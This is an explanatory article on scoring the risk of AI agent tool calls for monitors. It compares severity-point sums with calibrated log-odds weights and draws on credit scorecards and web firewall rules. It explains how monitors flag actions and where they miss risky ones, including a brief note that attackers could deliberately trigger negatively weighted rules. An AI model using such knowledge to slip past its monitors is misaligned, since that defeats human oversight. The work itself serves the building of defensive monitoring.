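# Additive point scores and calibrated probabilities for flagging risky AI agent actions

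## How agent actions are scored for risk

Risk scoring assigns a number to an action an AI agent is about to take, so that software or a person can decide whether to step in. The simplest method is to list warning signs, give each one points, and add up the points for the signs that are present. The alternative is to use the same signs to estimate a probability, such as a 4% chance that somebody would have wanted to stop the action, and to check these estimates against what happened. Banks have long used both kinds of score for loan applicants, and hospitals have used them for patients who may be getting worse. People who build monitors for AI agents now have to choose between them too.

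There is no agreed definition of an agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines one as an AI system with tools that let it act, for example by running code or sending messages. The language model inside the agent produces only text, so to act it writes a *tool call*, a request in a fixed format that names a tool and supplies the details, such as an email tool with an address and a message. Ordinary software then carries out the request and passes the result back to the model. Under the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools, the model picks and invokes tools on its own, though the standard advises that a human should always be able to deny a call.

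A working session is a long string of these calls, and most of them are routine. Anthropic had its model Claude rate the risk of 998,481 calls, drawn at random from its customers' traffic, on a scale from 1 to 10. The vast majority scored low, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. A monitor therefore has to find a few bad actions among a very large number of harmless ones, which causes much of the difficulty in scoring.

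### Between the request and the act

Because a tool call is only a request, software can inspect it before it runs. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) describes the usual cycle. The monitor suspends the call, projects the state the system would be in afterward, and compares that state with a policy. If the policy forbids it, the monitor discards the projected state and sends feedback to the agent, which can try something else. Otherwise the tool runs. Microsoft's Agent Control Specification, an open format for writing such checks, provides eight places in an agent's run where a check can go. The one just before a tool call executes matters most here, because a check on the tool's output can still raise an alarm but can't stop an action that has already happened, such as sending an email.

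The monitor's next step varies a little between products. GitHub offers allow, deny and ask, while Microsoft's format has allow, warn, deny and escalate. Some research monitors can also send a plan back for revision. Most of these options fall into four types: allow the action, log it, ask a person, or block it.

Logging is the easiest way to try out a new rule. AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* describes a mode in which the system evaluates a policy on every request but only logs the result. It also counts the requests on which the policy would have changed the decision, so a team can see what a rule would have blocked before enforcing it.

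In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) found that 15 of 21 production agent systems ask a person for approval while the agent is running. They also found that one request to tidy up a piece of code can set off dozens of prompts, and that people stop reading them. Anthropic reports in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approve 97% of permission prompts. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, the experimenters replaced one prompt in each session with a plainly dangerous command, and the testers caught it 13.6% of the time. The rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automatic reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands. The company was explaining why it made that reviewer the default, but the decline within sessions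 is hard to attribute to that motive, and needless prompts do seem to make later ones less effective.

Blocking an action can be less disruptive than it sounds, because an agent often finds another route. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, give a snapshot from inside OpenAI, where a second agent reviews any action the coding agent Codex wants to take outside its sandbox, the confined area in which it may work freely. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and denied 7. Codex continued by a safer path after four of the denials, and stopped and asked the user after the other three. Three denials in a row end the agent's turn, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*.

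Anthropic and OpenAI use language models to read each request and return a verdict. Many other products add up points for explicit warning signs, which is appealing because anyone can redo the sum by hand.

### A point score in commercial use

Palo Alto Networks, a security company, sells SaaS Agent Security, which scans the agents a business runs and labels each one Low, Medium, High or Critical. The company's *Risk Severity Calculations* describes the full method. Each type of risk has a severity label worth a fixed number of points, and the sum of the points determines the agent's label.

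| Label | Points for one risk with this label | Total that gives an agent this label |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 100 | 150 or more |
| High | 50 | 75 to 149 |
| Medium | 25 | 25 to 74 |
| Low | 10 | 0 to 24 |

Palo Alto Networks' product rates whole agents and the platforms they run on, not single actions. Its *Risk Recommendations* lists thirteen types of risk, and most are lasting features of the agent's setup, such as missing authentication or excessive permissions. A monitor that judges one tool call at a time needs different signals, but it can add them up the same way, and the totals then behave the same way.

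An agent whose only risk is rated Critical scores 100 and is labeled High, a milder label than the risk itself has. An agent with six medium risks scores 150 and is labeled Critical. It therefore ranks above an agent with a single risk that, by the company's description, could lead to a catastrophic event.

Six medium risks would make an agent Critical, but the list currently has only three medium types, and each presumably counts once. Three high risks also make an agent Critical, and the list has seven high types. For example, an agent scores 150 and is Critical if it keeps no audit log, does not mask personal data, and has an expired password that stops the scanner from reaching one of its applications. An agent whose only fault is that somebody wrote its core instructions to steal data scores 100 and is High, although the company advises disabling such an agent immediately.

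The first agent may be the more urgent case, but we can't tell from the points, because severity here describes how much damage a risk could do if someone exploited it and leaves out how likely that is. The company assigned the weights itself, and 100 points doesn't represent twice as much of any counted quantity as 50 points.

The method uses simple addition only for single agents. For an agent that directs others, it adds the agent's own score to the average score of the agents it directs. For a whole platform, it takes a weighted average in which a critical-risk agent counts 64 times as much as a low-risk one. In one of the company's own examples, a platform has two critical-risk agents at 180 points and 300 low-risk agents at 10. The stated formula gives about 61, which is Medium, but the documentation lists the score as 141.6, which is High.

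### An invented example, and the terms

From here on it helps to have a case in which every number is known. The figures that follow are invented.

A *risky action* is an agent action, such as a tool call, that a competent reviewer would have wanted to stop or check. All other actions are benign. The definition specifies a competent reviewer because the paid testers approved many dangerous commands, and a tired user's approval does not make an action benign. The *base rate* is the share of all actions that are risky, before anyone considers warning signs. In the example, it is one in 1,000. The reviewer in the Codex snapshot denied a similar share, 7 actions in 10,000, but a denial is only the reviewer's opinion, and the reviewer never saw what happened inside the sandbox.

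A *rule* is a test that the monitor applies to an action, and a *hit* is the event of that test firing. The example has two rules to begin with:

- Rule A fires when an action reads a credentials file, meaning a file that holds passwords or access keys. It fires on 40% of risky actions and 2% of benign ones.
- Rule C fires when an action sends data to an outside host that the agent has not contacted before. It fires on 30% of risky actions and 3% of benign ones.

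Both behaviours have innocent explanations. A program often needs a key to do its job, and every outside service is new once. For 100,000 actions, rule A gives these counts:

| | Risky | Benign | All actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule A fires | 40 | 1,998 | 2,038 |
| Rule A does not fire | 60 | 97,902 | 97,962 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Suppose the monitor flags every action on which rule A fires. The *detection rate* is the share of risky actions that it flags, 40 out of 100, or 40%. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of benign actions that it flags, 1,998 out of 99,900, or 2%. *Precision* is the share of flagged actions that are risky, 40 out of 2,038, or about 2%. People often confuse the last two measures, but they have different denominators and match here only by coincidence. About 98 of every 100 flags in this table are false, even though a 2% false-alarm rate makes the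 monitor sound nearly always right. Rule C does worse, with 30 true flags and 2,997 false ones.

The first two terms come from intrusion detection, which watches computer networks for break-ins. Axelsson (1999) argued that false alarms are the limiting factor for a detector when attacks are rare. In medicine, the detection rate is called sensitivity, and precision is called positive predictive value. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* explains that sensitivity can be treated as a stable property of a test, while positive predictive value rises and falls with how common the disease is. Rule A's precision likewise depends on how common risky actions are. If one action in 20 were risky, and the rule's two rates stayed the same, about half of the actions it flagged would be risky.

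Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports both rates for a real monitor. Its automatic reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls, which is the false-alarm rate. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user authorised, so its detection rate was 83%, though this is based on very few cases. At the invented base rate of one in 1,000, about five in six flags from a monitor with these rates would still be wrong.

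The *likelihood ratio* of a rule is how many times more often it fires on risky actions than on benign ones. Rule A's ratio is 40% / 2% = 20, and rule C's is 30% / 3% = 10. *Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values* points out that a test with a ratio of 1 is useless, because it fires equally often on both groups. The ratio measures how much a hit should change the estimated odds that an action is risky, whatever those odds were beforehand.

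The *odds* that an action is risky are the probability that it is risky divided by the probability that it is benign. A base rate of one in 1,000 gives odds of 1/999, and an even chance gives odds of 1. *Log-odds* are the logarithm of the odds, which for these two examples is about −6.9 and 0 using natural logarithms. Log-odds are useful here because logarithms turn multiplication into addition, and a point score is a sum.

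The *point score* of an action is the sum of the points for the rules that fired on it. The *threshold* is the score at or above which the monitor flags the action, holds it for approval or blocks it. If rules A and C were each worth 50 points, as a high risk is in the Palo Alto Networks table, an action on which both fired would score 100. With a threshold of 75, the monitor would flag that action but let through an action on which only A or only C fired.

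A *calibrated probability* matches observed frequency, so about 10% of the actions scored 10% prove risky. *Tutorial*, a guide to prediction research in medicine, describes the same test: of 100 people with a predicted risk of x%, x should go on to have the event. Nobody can test a score of 100 points this way until someone has worked out what share of the actions with that score turn out to be risky.

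*Double counting* means treating two hits that reflect the same fact as separate evidence. Suppose a new rule fires whenever a file path contains the word "secret". If an agent opens a file of keys with that word in its name, both the new rule and rule A fire, and the score goes up twice for a single read.

### Three questions that are easy to confuse

A points system involves at least three decisions, and a team can make each one separately.

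Vendors publicly disagree about how a monitor should combine its hits, and about whether enough minor findings can ever amount to a serious one. Akto's *Risk Score* is the sum of four factors, capped at 5. Sematext scores whole sessions of agent activity and avoids plain addition, because a long session with many small findings would look critical when it isn't. Instead, each further event moves the score towards 100 by a smaller step. Lakera rejects sums altogether and escalates particular combinations, so several conditions that are minor alone can together make a critical finding.

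A designer can choose the weights, as Palo Alto Networks did, or calculate them from records of past actions, as one could with the 20 and the 10 for rules A and C. Weights from either source can be combined in a plain sum or in some other way.

A risk score can look like a probability without being one. Sematext's session score runs from 0 to 100, and a score of 80 is the top of its High band, not an 80% chance that something is wrong.

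## Setting points so that a total has a meaning

A total of 80 points can correspond to a definite chance that an action is risky, but only if each rule's points are proportional to the logarithm of that rule's likelihood ratio. This follows from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence.

### Why adding can be right

Take the same 100,000 invented actions, 100 of them risky and 99,900 benign. The odds that an action is risky are 100 to 99,900, or 1 to 999. Now set aside every action on which rule A does not fire. This leaves 40% of the risky actions and 2% of the benign ones, or 40 against 1,998. The odds have gone up by a factor of 40% / 2%, which is A's likelihood ratio of 20. The same reasoning works for any rule and any starting odds:

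odds after a hit = odds before the hit × likelihood ratio of the rule

Next, set aside every remaining action on which rule C does not fire. If C fires on 30% of the remaining risky actions and 3% of the remaining benign ones, this leaves 12 risky actions and about 60 benign ones. The odds have gone up again, by C's ratio of 10:

1/999 × 20 × 10 = 200/999, or about 0.2

Odds of 0.2 correspond to a probability of 0.2 / 1.2, or 16.7%, which matches 12 actions out of 72. A hit on A alone made an action about 2% likely to be risky, and a hit on C alone about 1%, so the two together are much stronger evidence than either one.

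Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a sum. With natural logarithms, the example becomes:

−6.91 + 3.00 + 2.30 = −1.61

The first number is the log-odds of the base rate, the next two come from rules A and C, and the result is the logarithm of 0.2. A program that adds a fixed amount for each hit therefore applies Bayes' rule, if the amounts are right. Another reason to use log-odds, according to Arbital's *Bayes' rule*, is that they make the strength of a piece of evidence easier to grasp. For example, rule A adds 3.00 whether it moves an action from 0.1% to 2% or from 50% to 95%.

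The calculation assumed that rule C, which fires on 30% of all risky actions, also fires on 30% of the risky actions where A has already fired. It made the same assumption about C's 3% rate on benign actions. Hits on the two rules must therefore be independent among risky actions and also among benign ones. The statistician I. J. Good gives the same two conditions in *Weight of Evidence*. Hits don't have to be independent across all actions, and normally they won't be. In the example, A and C fire together on 72 actions in 100,000, rather than the 62 that independence across all actions would give, because risky actions set off both rules more often. If either condition fails, as it may when one command both reads a key and sends it away, the plain sum can be too high or too low.

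A rule that stays silent also provides evidence. Rule A is silent on 60% of risky actions and 98% of benign ones, so its silence has a ratio of 0.60/0.98, or about 0.61, and lowers the odds by more than a third. An action on which C fires and A does not is 0.6% likely to be risky, where C's hit alone would suggest 1%. Counting silences for both rules gives these results:

| Rules that fire | Risky actions | Benign actions | Share that is risky |
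|---|---|---|---|
| A and C | 12 | 60 | 16.7% |
| A only | 28 | 1,938 | 1.4% |
| C only | 18 | 2,937 | 0.6% |
| Neither | 42 | 94,965 | 0.04% |

Of the 100 risky actions, the 42 in the last row set off neither rule, so they get the same score as nearly 95,000 harmless ones. Changing the points can't separate the two groups; only adding another rule could.

### Who supplies which number

The formula separates the base rate from the quality of the rule. Szolovits (1999) applied this separation to intrusion detectors in *Detectors should be characterized by likelihood ratios, not posterior probabilities*. One detector's report contained the line "Certainty: 60", which a presenter explained as the designer's estimate that 60% of such alarms were real attacks. Szolovits objected that a designer cannot know that percentage, because it depends on where the detector is installed.

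Szolovits gave the example of a very good detector with a likelihood ratio of 100. On the computer of a student with a slow dial-up connection, where the odds of a break-in are 1 to 10,000, an alarm means about a 1% chance of a real attack. On an IT department's machine, after hackers have announced an attack, the odds might be 1 to 2, and the same alarm means about a 98% chance. He concluded that the designer should supply the likelihood ratio and leave the prior odds to the people who know the setting.

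Operators can also combine ratios from different detectors. If two detectors work independently, the operator multiplies both ratios by a single set of prior odds. There is no sensible way to merge two reported probabilities, because each already includes somebody's guess at the base rate. Since ratios leave the base rate out, one team can write an agent monitor's rules and assign their points, while each team that runs an agent decides how common risky actions are in its own work.

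### Weight of evidence

The logarithm of a likelihood ratio is known as the *weight of evidence*. People added up weights of evidence by hand long before they had computers. *A. M. Turing's statistical work in World War II* (Good, 1979) describes how Alan Turing used them for wartime codebreaking. Turing named the unit a *ban*, after Banbury, where the codebreakers' scoring sheets were printed. One ban is a factor of ten in the odds, and a *deciban* is a tenth of a ban. Good, who was Turing's main statistical assistant in 1941, thought that a deciban or half a deciban was about the smallest change in evidence that human intuition could notice.

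In the invented example, the base rate puts an action 30 decibans below even odds, rule A is worth 13 decibans, and rule C is worth 10. Adding these puts an action that hits both rules 7 decibans below even odds, a probability of 16.6%.

Lenders calculate a weight of evidence for each category of each fact they know about an applicant. A *scorecard*, the usual form of a credit score, might divide the share of available credit that an applicant uses into several ranges, and each range gets its own weight. Translated to agent actions, the formula is:

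weight of evidence = ln (share of risky actions in the category / share of benign actions in the category)

*An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2025) shows that this equals the log-odds within the category minus the log-odds in the whole population. A weight of zero therefore means average risk. Sudjianto and Burakov put good borrowers in the numerator, as lenders often do, so their positive weights mean below-average risk.

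A rule is a fact with only two categories, firing and not firing. Rule A's weight is ln 20, or 3.00, when it fires and ln 0.61, or −0.49, when it does not. Because not firing has its own weight, the scorecard counts it without any special treatment.

The next step, according to *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023), is to fit a logistic regression to the weights. This statistical method looks at past cases, which for lenders exclude the applicants they refused, and finds the multipliers that make a sum of this form fit the outcomes best:

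log-odds = a + b₁ × (first weight) + b₂ × (second weight) + …

If the independence conditions held exactly and there were enough data, every *b* would be 1, *a* would be the log-odds of the base rate, and the regression would reproduce the simple sum. In real credit files the facts overlap, and the multipliers adjust for that overlap.

Fixed points do not adjust to the individual case. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, point out that using 85% of one's credit gets the same weight in a fifteen-year file with no missed payments as in a two-year file with recent missed payments. Similarly, an agent monitor with fixed points gives a read of a credentials file 43 points whether the user asked for a deployment, which needs the credentials, or a spelling correction, which doesn't. A designer can deal with this only by writing a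 more specific rule.

### Choosing a scale

Log-odds such as −1.61 are awkward to read, so lenders convert them to points. They choose how many points should double the odds, and they choose one score that should correspond to particular odds. These two choices fix everything else:

score = offset + factor × ln (odds)

factor = points to double the odds / ln 2

offset = chosen score − factor × ln (odds at that score)

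The documentation of toad, a software package for building scorecards, gives a common example in which a score of 600 means 50 good borrowers for every bad one, and every 20 points doubles the odds. The factor is 20 / ln 2, or 28.85, and the offset is 487.12. A score of 620 then means odds of 100 to 1, and 580 means 25 to 1. Higher scores mean lower risk here because the odds are those of repayment.

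To get points for each category, a lender splits the constants evenly among the *n* facts on the scorecard. Datrics' *Scorecard*, the documentation of a commercial tool, gives the formula:

points for a category = offset / n + factor × (b × weight of evidence + a / n)

Anyone can then find an applicant's score by looking up one number for each fact and adding them, without knowing about *a*, *b* or logarithms.

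For the agent example, it is more natural for high scores to mean danger, so the odds are those of risky to benign. A score of 0 means the base rate of one in 1,000, and every 10 points double the odds, so the factor is 10 / ln 2, or 14.43. Rule A is worth 14.43 × 3.00, or about 43 points, and rule C is worth about 33. Going from the base odds of 1 to 999 to even odds takes about 100 points. An action that triggers both rules scores 76, 24 points short of even odds.

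This version doesn't count a rule's failure to fire as evidence. To include that evidence, a designer can raise A to 50 points and C to 38, and move the total for even odds to 111. Rules that don't fire can still score zero, because only the difference between a rule's scores when it fires and when it doesn't affects how actions compare, so the points for firing can include the whole difference. With two rules the correction makes a modest difference, and 43 and 33 points are easier to follow.

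If the team runs the same rules on an agent for which one action in 20 is risky, A and C keep their points and only the total needed for even odds changes, from 100 to 42. An action that triggers only rule A then has at least an even chance of being risky.

Lenders often round their scores to whole numbers, which *Cubic Ridge Regression for Scaling Machine Learning Credit Risk Scores* (2025) attributes to a wish for a user-friendly score. How much this costs depends on the scale:

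| | 10 points per doubling | 10 points per factor of ten (decibans) | 1 point per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule A | 43 | 13 | 4 |
| Rule C | 33 | 10 | 3 |
| Even odds | 100 | 30 | 10 |
| Probability when both fire (exactly 16.7%) | 15.9% | 16.6% | 11.1% |

Decibans do best here only because these ratios happen to be close to whole numbers of decibans. In general, rounding can shift a rule by up to half a point. This changes the odds by at most 3.5% with 10 points per doubling, but by up to 41% with 1 point per doubling, and these errors can add up when many rules fire.

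Turing's team of codebreakers had the same problem. Good recalls in his survey that they at first wrote entries such as 3.6 decibans. He suggested leaving out the decimal point or, better still, counting in half-decibans, which lost little accuracy and saved much writing and eyestrain. He thought it probably reduced arithmetic mistakes too.

Rounding to a whole point also matters less than the uncertainty in the ratios. Sudjianto and Burakov (2025) give the sampling variance of a weight of evidence as 1 divided by the number of good cases in the category plus 1 divided by the number of bad ones. Even with 100,000 labelled actions, Rule A fired on only 40 risky actions and 1,998 benign ones, so its 43 points have a standard error of about 2.3 points, nearly all of it due to the small number of risky actions.

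### Severity is a different quantity

On the scale above, 100 points multiply the odds by about 1,000 and 50 points multiply them by 32. Palo Alto Networks gives a critical risk 100 points and a high one 50, but these points rate severity alone, so they don't correspond to any change in the odds. Security scores often rate only severity. For example, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of software flaws from 0 to 10. *Vulnerability Metrics*, a page of the US government's National Vulnerability Database, states that "CVSS is not a measure of risk" and describes it as one factor in deciding what to fix first.

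Bayes' rule does not justify adding severities. *Recursive Governance* (2026) gives each of an agent's tools a weight, from 0.5 for reading internal data to 5.0 for an irreversible action such as a wire transfer. Adding these weights makes ten tools that only read internal data count as much as one that can move money. The paper calls this a structural flaw and replaces the sum with a bounded one. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) mostly avoids sums. It grades a harmful run by the worst level the agent reached, such as an irreversible action that affects only the user, or one that gains the agent new privileges. It reserves a top level for harmful actions that escalate.

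Other scores combine likelihood and severity in one total. *SkillVetBench* (Hossain, Puppala and colleagues, 2026) rates agent skills, which are packages of instructions and tools that people share online. A language model grades each skill from 0 to 3 on five features, and a weighted sum of the grades gives a score out of 10. The features include how easily somebody could hijack the skill's instructions, which bears on likelihood, as well as whether its actions are irreversible and how far the harm could spread, which are about severity.

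Their worked example is a skill that searches a mailbox and deletes matching messages. It gets 3 for ease of hijacking and 1 for spread, and its total is 7.2, or High. Because the formula weights these two grades equally, a skill with them swapped, hard to hijack but able to harm other organisations, would also score 7.2, although the two skills need different precautions. Hossain and colleagues do publish the grades beside the total, and they keep the score separate from CVSS and from the model's verdict because merging them would hide useful disagreements. The same argument seems to apply to merging the grades into one total.

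A mixed total can also put actions in the wrong order. Suppose a monitor adds the points for rules A and C, and then adds 10 points if an action could do minor damage or 50 if it could do serious damage. The two actions below are invented:

| | Upload using a test key | Payment through a new supplier's site |
|---|---|---|
| Rules that fire | A and C | C only |
| Points from the rules | 76 | 33 |
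| Points for severity | 10 | 50 |
| Total | 86 | 83 |
| Probability that it is risky | 16.7% | 0.6% |
| Loss if it is risky | $200 | $200,000 |
| Probability × loss | $33 | about $1,200 |

With a threshold of 85, the monitor would stop the upload and let the payment through, although the payment's expected loss is about 36 times as large. This is risk inversion, one of 24 problems with this style of scoring that Krisper lists in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*. Another is range compression, which also occurs here because a loss of $200,000 and one of $20 million would both get 50 points.

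Careful scaling could fix the ranking. Multiplying a probability by a loss is the same as adding their logarithms, so a designer could give 10 points for every doubling of the loss. The payment would then get about 100 more severity points than the upload and rank well above it. But the total would still not correspond to a probability, so nobody could check it against the share of actions that turned out to be risky. It would also give the same number to a likely nuisance and an unlikely disaster, even though a question to the user may be enough for the nuisance and the disaster might call for a second person's approval. It is simpler to keep the probability and the loss as separate numbers and multiply them when deciding.

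Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *CASEL*, do this for every tool call. They start from two calls that are each 20% likely to be mistaken, a search that the agent can easily repeat and a transfer that nobody can undo. Their system estimates the probability of failure and the consequence separately. It starts the consequence at a fixed severity for each tool and adjusts it for the details of the call, such as the amount of money. Reversibility determines which safeguards are available but does not enter the product. For example, a sandbox is an option only for changes that are reversible or that the system can rehearse.

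They tested several ways of ranking calls in a simulation with 20 runs of 120,000 actions each. All the methods had the same safeguards and the same computing budget:

| Calls ranked by | Task runs with a seriously harmful action | Average harm per task run | Calls sent to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of failure | 14.75% | 0.184 | 6.9% |
| Consequence | 4.38% | 0.136 | 13.8% |
| Probability × consequence | 5.82% | 0.120 | 12.6% |

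The product gave the lowest average harm of the three. Ranking by consequence alone prevented slightly more of the serious incidents, but it let through more harm overall and completed fewer tasks. Probability alone did worst on both measures of harm, though it asked people for approval about half as often. The simulation relied on assumptions about how well each safeguard works and how consequences vary between types of action, so the size of these gaps may not carry over to real agents. Still, the result suggests that a monitor with excellent probabilities can do badly if it doesn't account for consequences.

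### The case for points

People can favour point scores without believing that they predict best. *Logistic Regression and the Scorecard*, a textbook chapter, concedes that better methods exist but argues that none of them meets all of a lender's needs at once. It says a good scorecard is easy to audit and monitor, can handle ten thousand requests per second with little computation, and is very easy to explain to a rejected applicant.

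The US rule known as Regulation B requires a lender that refuses an application to give specific reasons or tell the applicant of the right to ask for them. The reasons must relate to factors the lender considered or scored, and a point score provides them with little extra work. A monitor could likewise show a reviewer that an action scored 76, with 43 points for reading a credentials file and 33 for contacting a new host. The reviewer can check each fact, and may recognize the new host as a customer's.

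Even readable points need a baseline, and the choice of baseline can change the main reason for a score. In a simulation by Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), one refused applicant had a recent serious delinquency and was using 53% of the available credit. The delinquency was the main reason for the applicant's lower standing relative to a broad sample of applicants who had narrowly passed. Credit use became the main reason when the same applicant, scored by the same model, was compared with passing applicants who had more similar payment histories. An agent monitor largely avoids this problem because the natural baseline is an action that triggered no rules and scored zero.

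Auditing is straightforward for a similar reason. *An Overview on the Landscape of R Packages for Credit Scoring* (2020) notes that a person can work out a scorecard total by hand. An auditor with a log of which rules fired can therefore redo any past decision without the original software. If somebody proposes raising rule C from 33 points to 40, the team can list which past actions would have crossed the threshold. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) says regulators require scorecards to provide this kind of breakdown by factor.

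These reasons support using a sum, but not arbitrary weights. Points of 43 and 33 are as easy to read, add and audit as 50 and 50, and their total can also be converted to a probability. Transparency involves a trade-off only when the alternative is a model that does not add up its evidence, such as a large collection of decision trees.

The remaining argument for points is that a team can use them on the first day, before anyone has labelled any actions as risky or benign. Hossain and colleagues, for example, call their weights "a design choice, not a fitted parameter". A team without labels can still aim for the right scale by estimating likelihood ratios. Good argued that in legal cases it must be easier to judge the ratio directly than to judge its two probabilities separately, because both are usually tiny. He recommended splitting the evidence into pieces and checking the judgments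 against one another.

Almost all agent actions are benign, so a rule's false-alarm rate is close to the rate at which it fires on all traffic. A team could measure that overall rate by running the rule for a while without enforcing it. Rule A, for example, fires on 2.04% of all actions and 2% of benign ones. The team would still have to guess the other half of the ratio, which is how often the rule fires on risky actions. If the team guesses 20% and the true figure is 40%, rule A gets 33 points instead of 43, which can put some actions in the wrong order. A wrong guess at the base rate does less harm to the ranking because it shifts every score by the same amount, but it makes every probability read from the score wrong.

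## Learning the weights from labelled cases

Once a team has labelled some past actions as risky or benign, it can calculate the rules' weights instead of guessing them. Logistic regression, which lenders use to adjust for overlapping facts, can fit all the weights together, so each one reflects how much a hit on that rule adds after accounting for the other rules.

### One weight per rule

A logistic regression on rule hits has one weight for each rule and one constant:

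log-odds = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Each *x* is 1 if the rule fires on the action and 0 if it doesn't, so the result is the constant plus the weights of the rules that fired. An S-shaped curve then converts this sum to a probability:

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−log-odds))

The curve always rises, so an action with a higher sum gets a higher probability. A monitor can therefore set its threshold on the sum instead of the probability and flag the same actions.

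To fit the weights, a program tries a set of values, calculates a probability for every labelled action, and measures the error with the *logistic loss*. The loss for each action is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct label. If the model gives an action a 16.7% chance of being risky, the loss is 1.79 if the action was risky and 0.18 if it was benign. The program adjusts the weights until no change lowers the total loss. For each rule, the probabilities of the actions on which it fired then add up to the number of those actions that were risky. In the invented data, for example, rule A fired on 2,038 actions, of which 40 were risky, and the probabilities of those 2,038 actions add up to 40.

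The fitted weights there are 3.49 for rule A and 2.63 for rule C, with a constant of −7.72. They correspond to the earlier 50 and 38 points, because regression automatically accounts for the evidence a rule provides when it doesn't fire.

Regression can go wrong when labels are scarce. Suppose a rule has fired on three risky actions and no benign ones. The loss keeps falling as the rule's weight grows, so the best-fitting weight is infinite. To prevent this, most programs add a penalty on large weights to the loss. There are two common kinds:

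- *Ridge* adds a multiple of the sum of the squared weights. It shrinks every weight towards zero but rarely all the way, because the square of a tiny weight costs almost nothing.
- *Lasso* adds a multiple of the sum of the weights' absolute sizes. Here the first bit of weight costs as much as any later bit, so a rule whose hits barely improve the fit gets a weight of exactly zero and drops out.

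A team usually chooses the penalty's strength by trying several values and keeping the one that works best on labelled actions not used in the fitting.

### Hand-set points in a web firewall

Web security researchers have tried both hand-set and learned points on the same rules, which allows an unusually direct comparison. The rules are the OWASP Core Rule Set (CRS), a free collection for web application firewalls, which inspect requests before they reach a website. Firewalls from Google, Microsoft and Cloudflare use the CRS, as does ModSecurity, a well-known open-source firewall.

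CRS's *Anomaly Scoring* describes a firewall that adds points for each rule a request matches, based on the rule's severity: 5 for critical, 4 for error, 3 for warning and 2 for notice. The firewall blocks the request if the total reaches a threshold, 5 by default. Operators can change the points for each severity but rarely do.

They can also choose among four *paranoia levels*. Level 1 is the default. Each higher level adds rules to those of the level below, which tends to catch more attacks but also causes more false alarms.

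An attack's total score in this system depends partly on how many rules cover that type of attack. More than 50 rules cover SQL injection, in which an attacker enters database code where a website expects ordinary text, such as a username that makes the database skip the password check. A real SQL injection attack can easily score 15 or 20 points, according to CRS, while a rare attack with a single rule scores 5. As in the Palo Alto Networks table, the points reflect severity, here as judged by the experts who wrote the rules.

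### The same rules with learned weights

Scano, Floris and colleagues (2024), in *ModSec-Learn*, kept the rules for SQL injection but replaced their points. They took 508,529 legitimate samples from a public collection of real-world traffic. That collection held only 458 attacks, so they added more from other public collections and from SQLmap, a testing tool that can also disguise the attacks it generates. They drew 25,000 legitimate samples and 25,000 attacks at random, trained their models on 40,000 of these and tested them on the other 10,000. Of the 60 rules, 52 fired at least once on the training data, and the models received only the hits on these 52.

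The table shows the share of attacks that each method detected when its threshold allowed a false-alarm rate of 1%.

| Method | Level 1 (20 rules) | Level 2 (51 rules) | Level 3 (58 rules) | Level 4 (60 rules) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-set points | 92.50% | 75.45% | 68.55% | 68.55% |
| Logistic regression (lasso) | 92.50% | 99.34% | 99.35% | 99.35% |
| Random forest | 92.50% | 99.41% | 99.45% | 99.45% |

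Adding more rules made the sum with hand-set weights perform worse. The extra rules also fire on benign requests, so the threshold has to rise to keep false alarms at 1%, and attacks that trigger only a few rules then fall below it. Logistic regression could use the extra rules because it gave the unreliable ones little weight.

A random forest takes a vote among many decision trees, so it can respond to particular combinations of hits. With all the rules, it detected only 0.10 percentage points more than logistic regression, or about five of the 5,000 attacks in the test. Logistic regression had already gained almost 31 points over the hand-set sum, so nearly all of the improvement came from better weights rather than from dropping the additive form.

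Better weights made no difference at level 1, probably because most of the missed attacks set off none of those 20 rules. Similarly, 42 of the 100 risky actions in the invented example set off neither A nor C.

Scano and colleagues report a gain of more than 45%, which is a relative increase over the hand-set sum's worst result. An operator who had stayed at the default level would have gained about 7 percentage points. The learned models also benefited from training on samples from the same collections as the test samples. Most of the attacks came from different collections than the benign samples, so some weights may reflect quirks of those collections.

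The lasso penalty gave 18 rules a weight of zero, and detection was as good as with ridge, which kept them. Some rules got negative weights, so a hit on one lowers the estimated probability of an attack. CRS doesn't allow this, because every hit adds at least 2 points. Negative weights can be risky in a monitor, since an attacker who knows about one could trigger that rule on purpose. A team can avoid them by requiring every weight to be zero or more.

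Half of the samples were attacks, a far higher share than in normal traffic. This makes precision look much better than it would be in practice, though it doesn't distort the detection and false-alarm rates. If one request in 1,000 were an attack, and a firewall detected 99.35% of attacks with a 1% false-alarm rate, only about one in eleven of its flags would be correct. The artificial mix also raises the model's constant, so its probabilities are much too high until someone corrects them. For example, a model fitted to an even mix of the invented actions would give an action that triggers both A and C a 99.5% chance of being risky, when the true figure is 16.7%.

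### Later work, and attackers who adapt

In *ModSec-AdvLearn*, Floris, Scano and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison on a second dataset, made up of generated database queries. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the hand-set sum detected 66.82% of attacks at its best level. Logistic regression detected 86.60% using 29 of the 62 rules they counted, and a random forest detected 87.00%. They concluded that models that add up weights are sufficient, and noted that an operator can put the learned weights directly into the existing rules.

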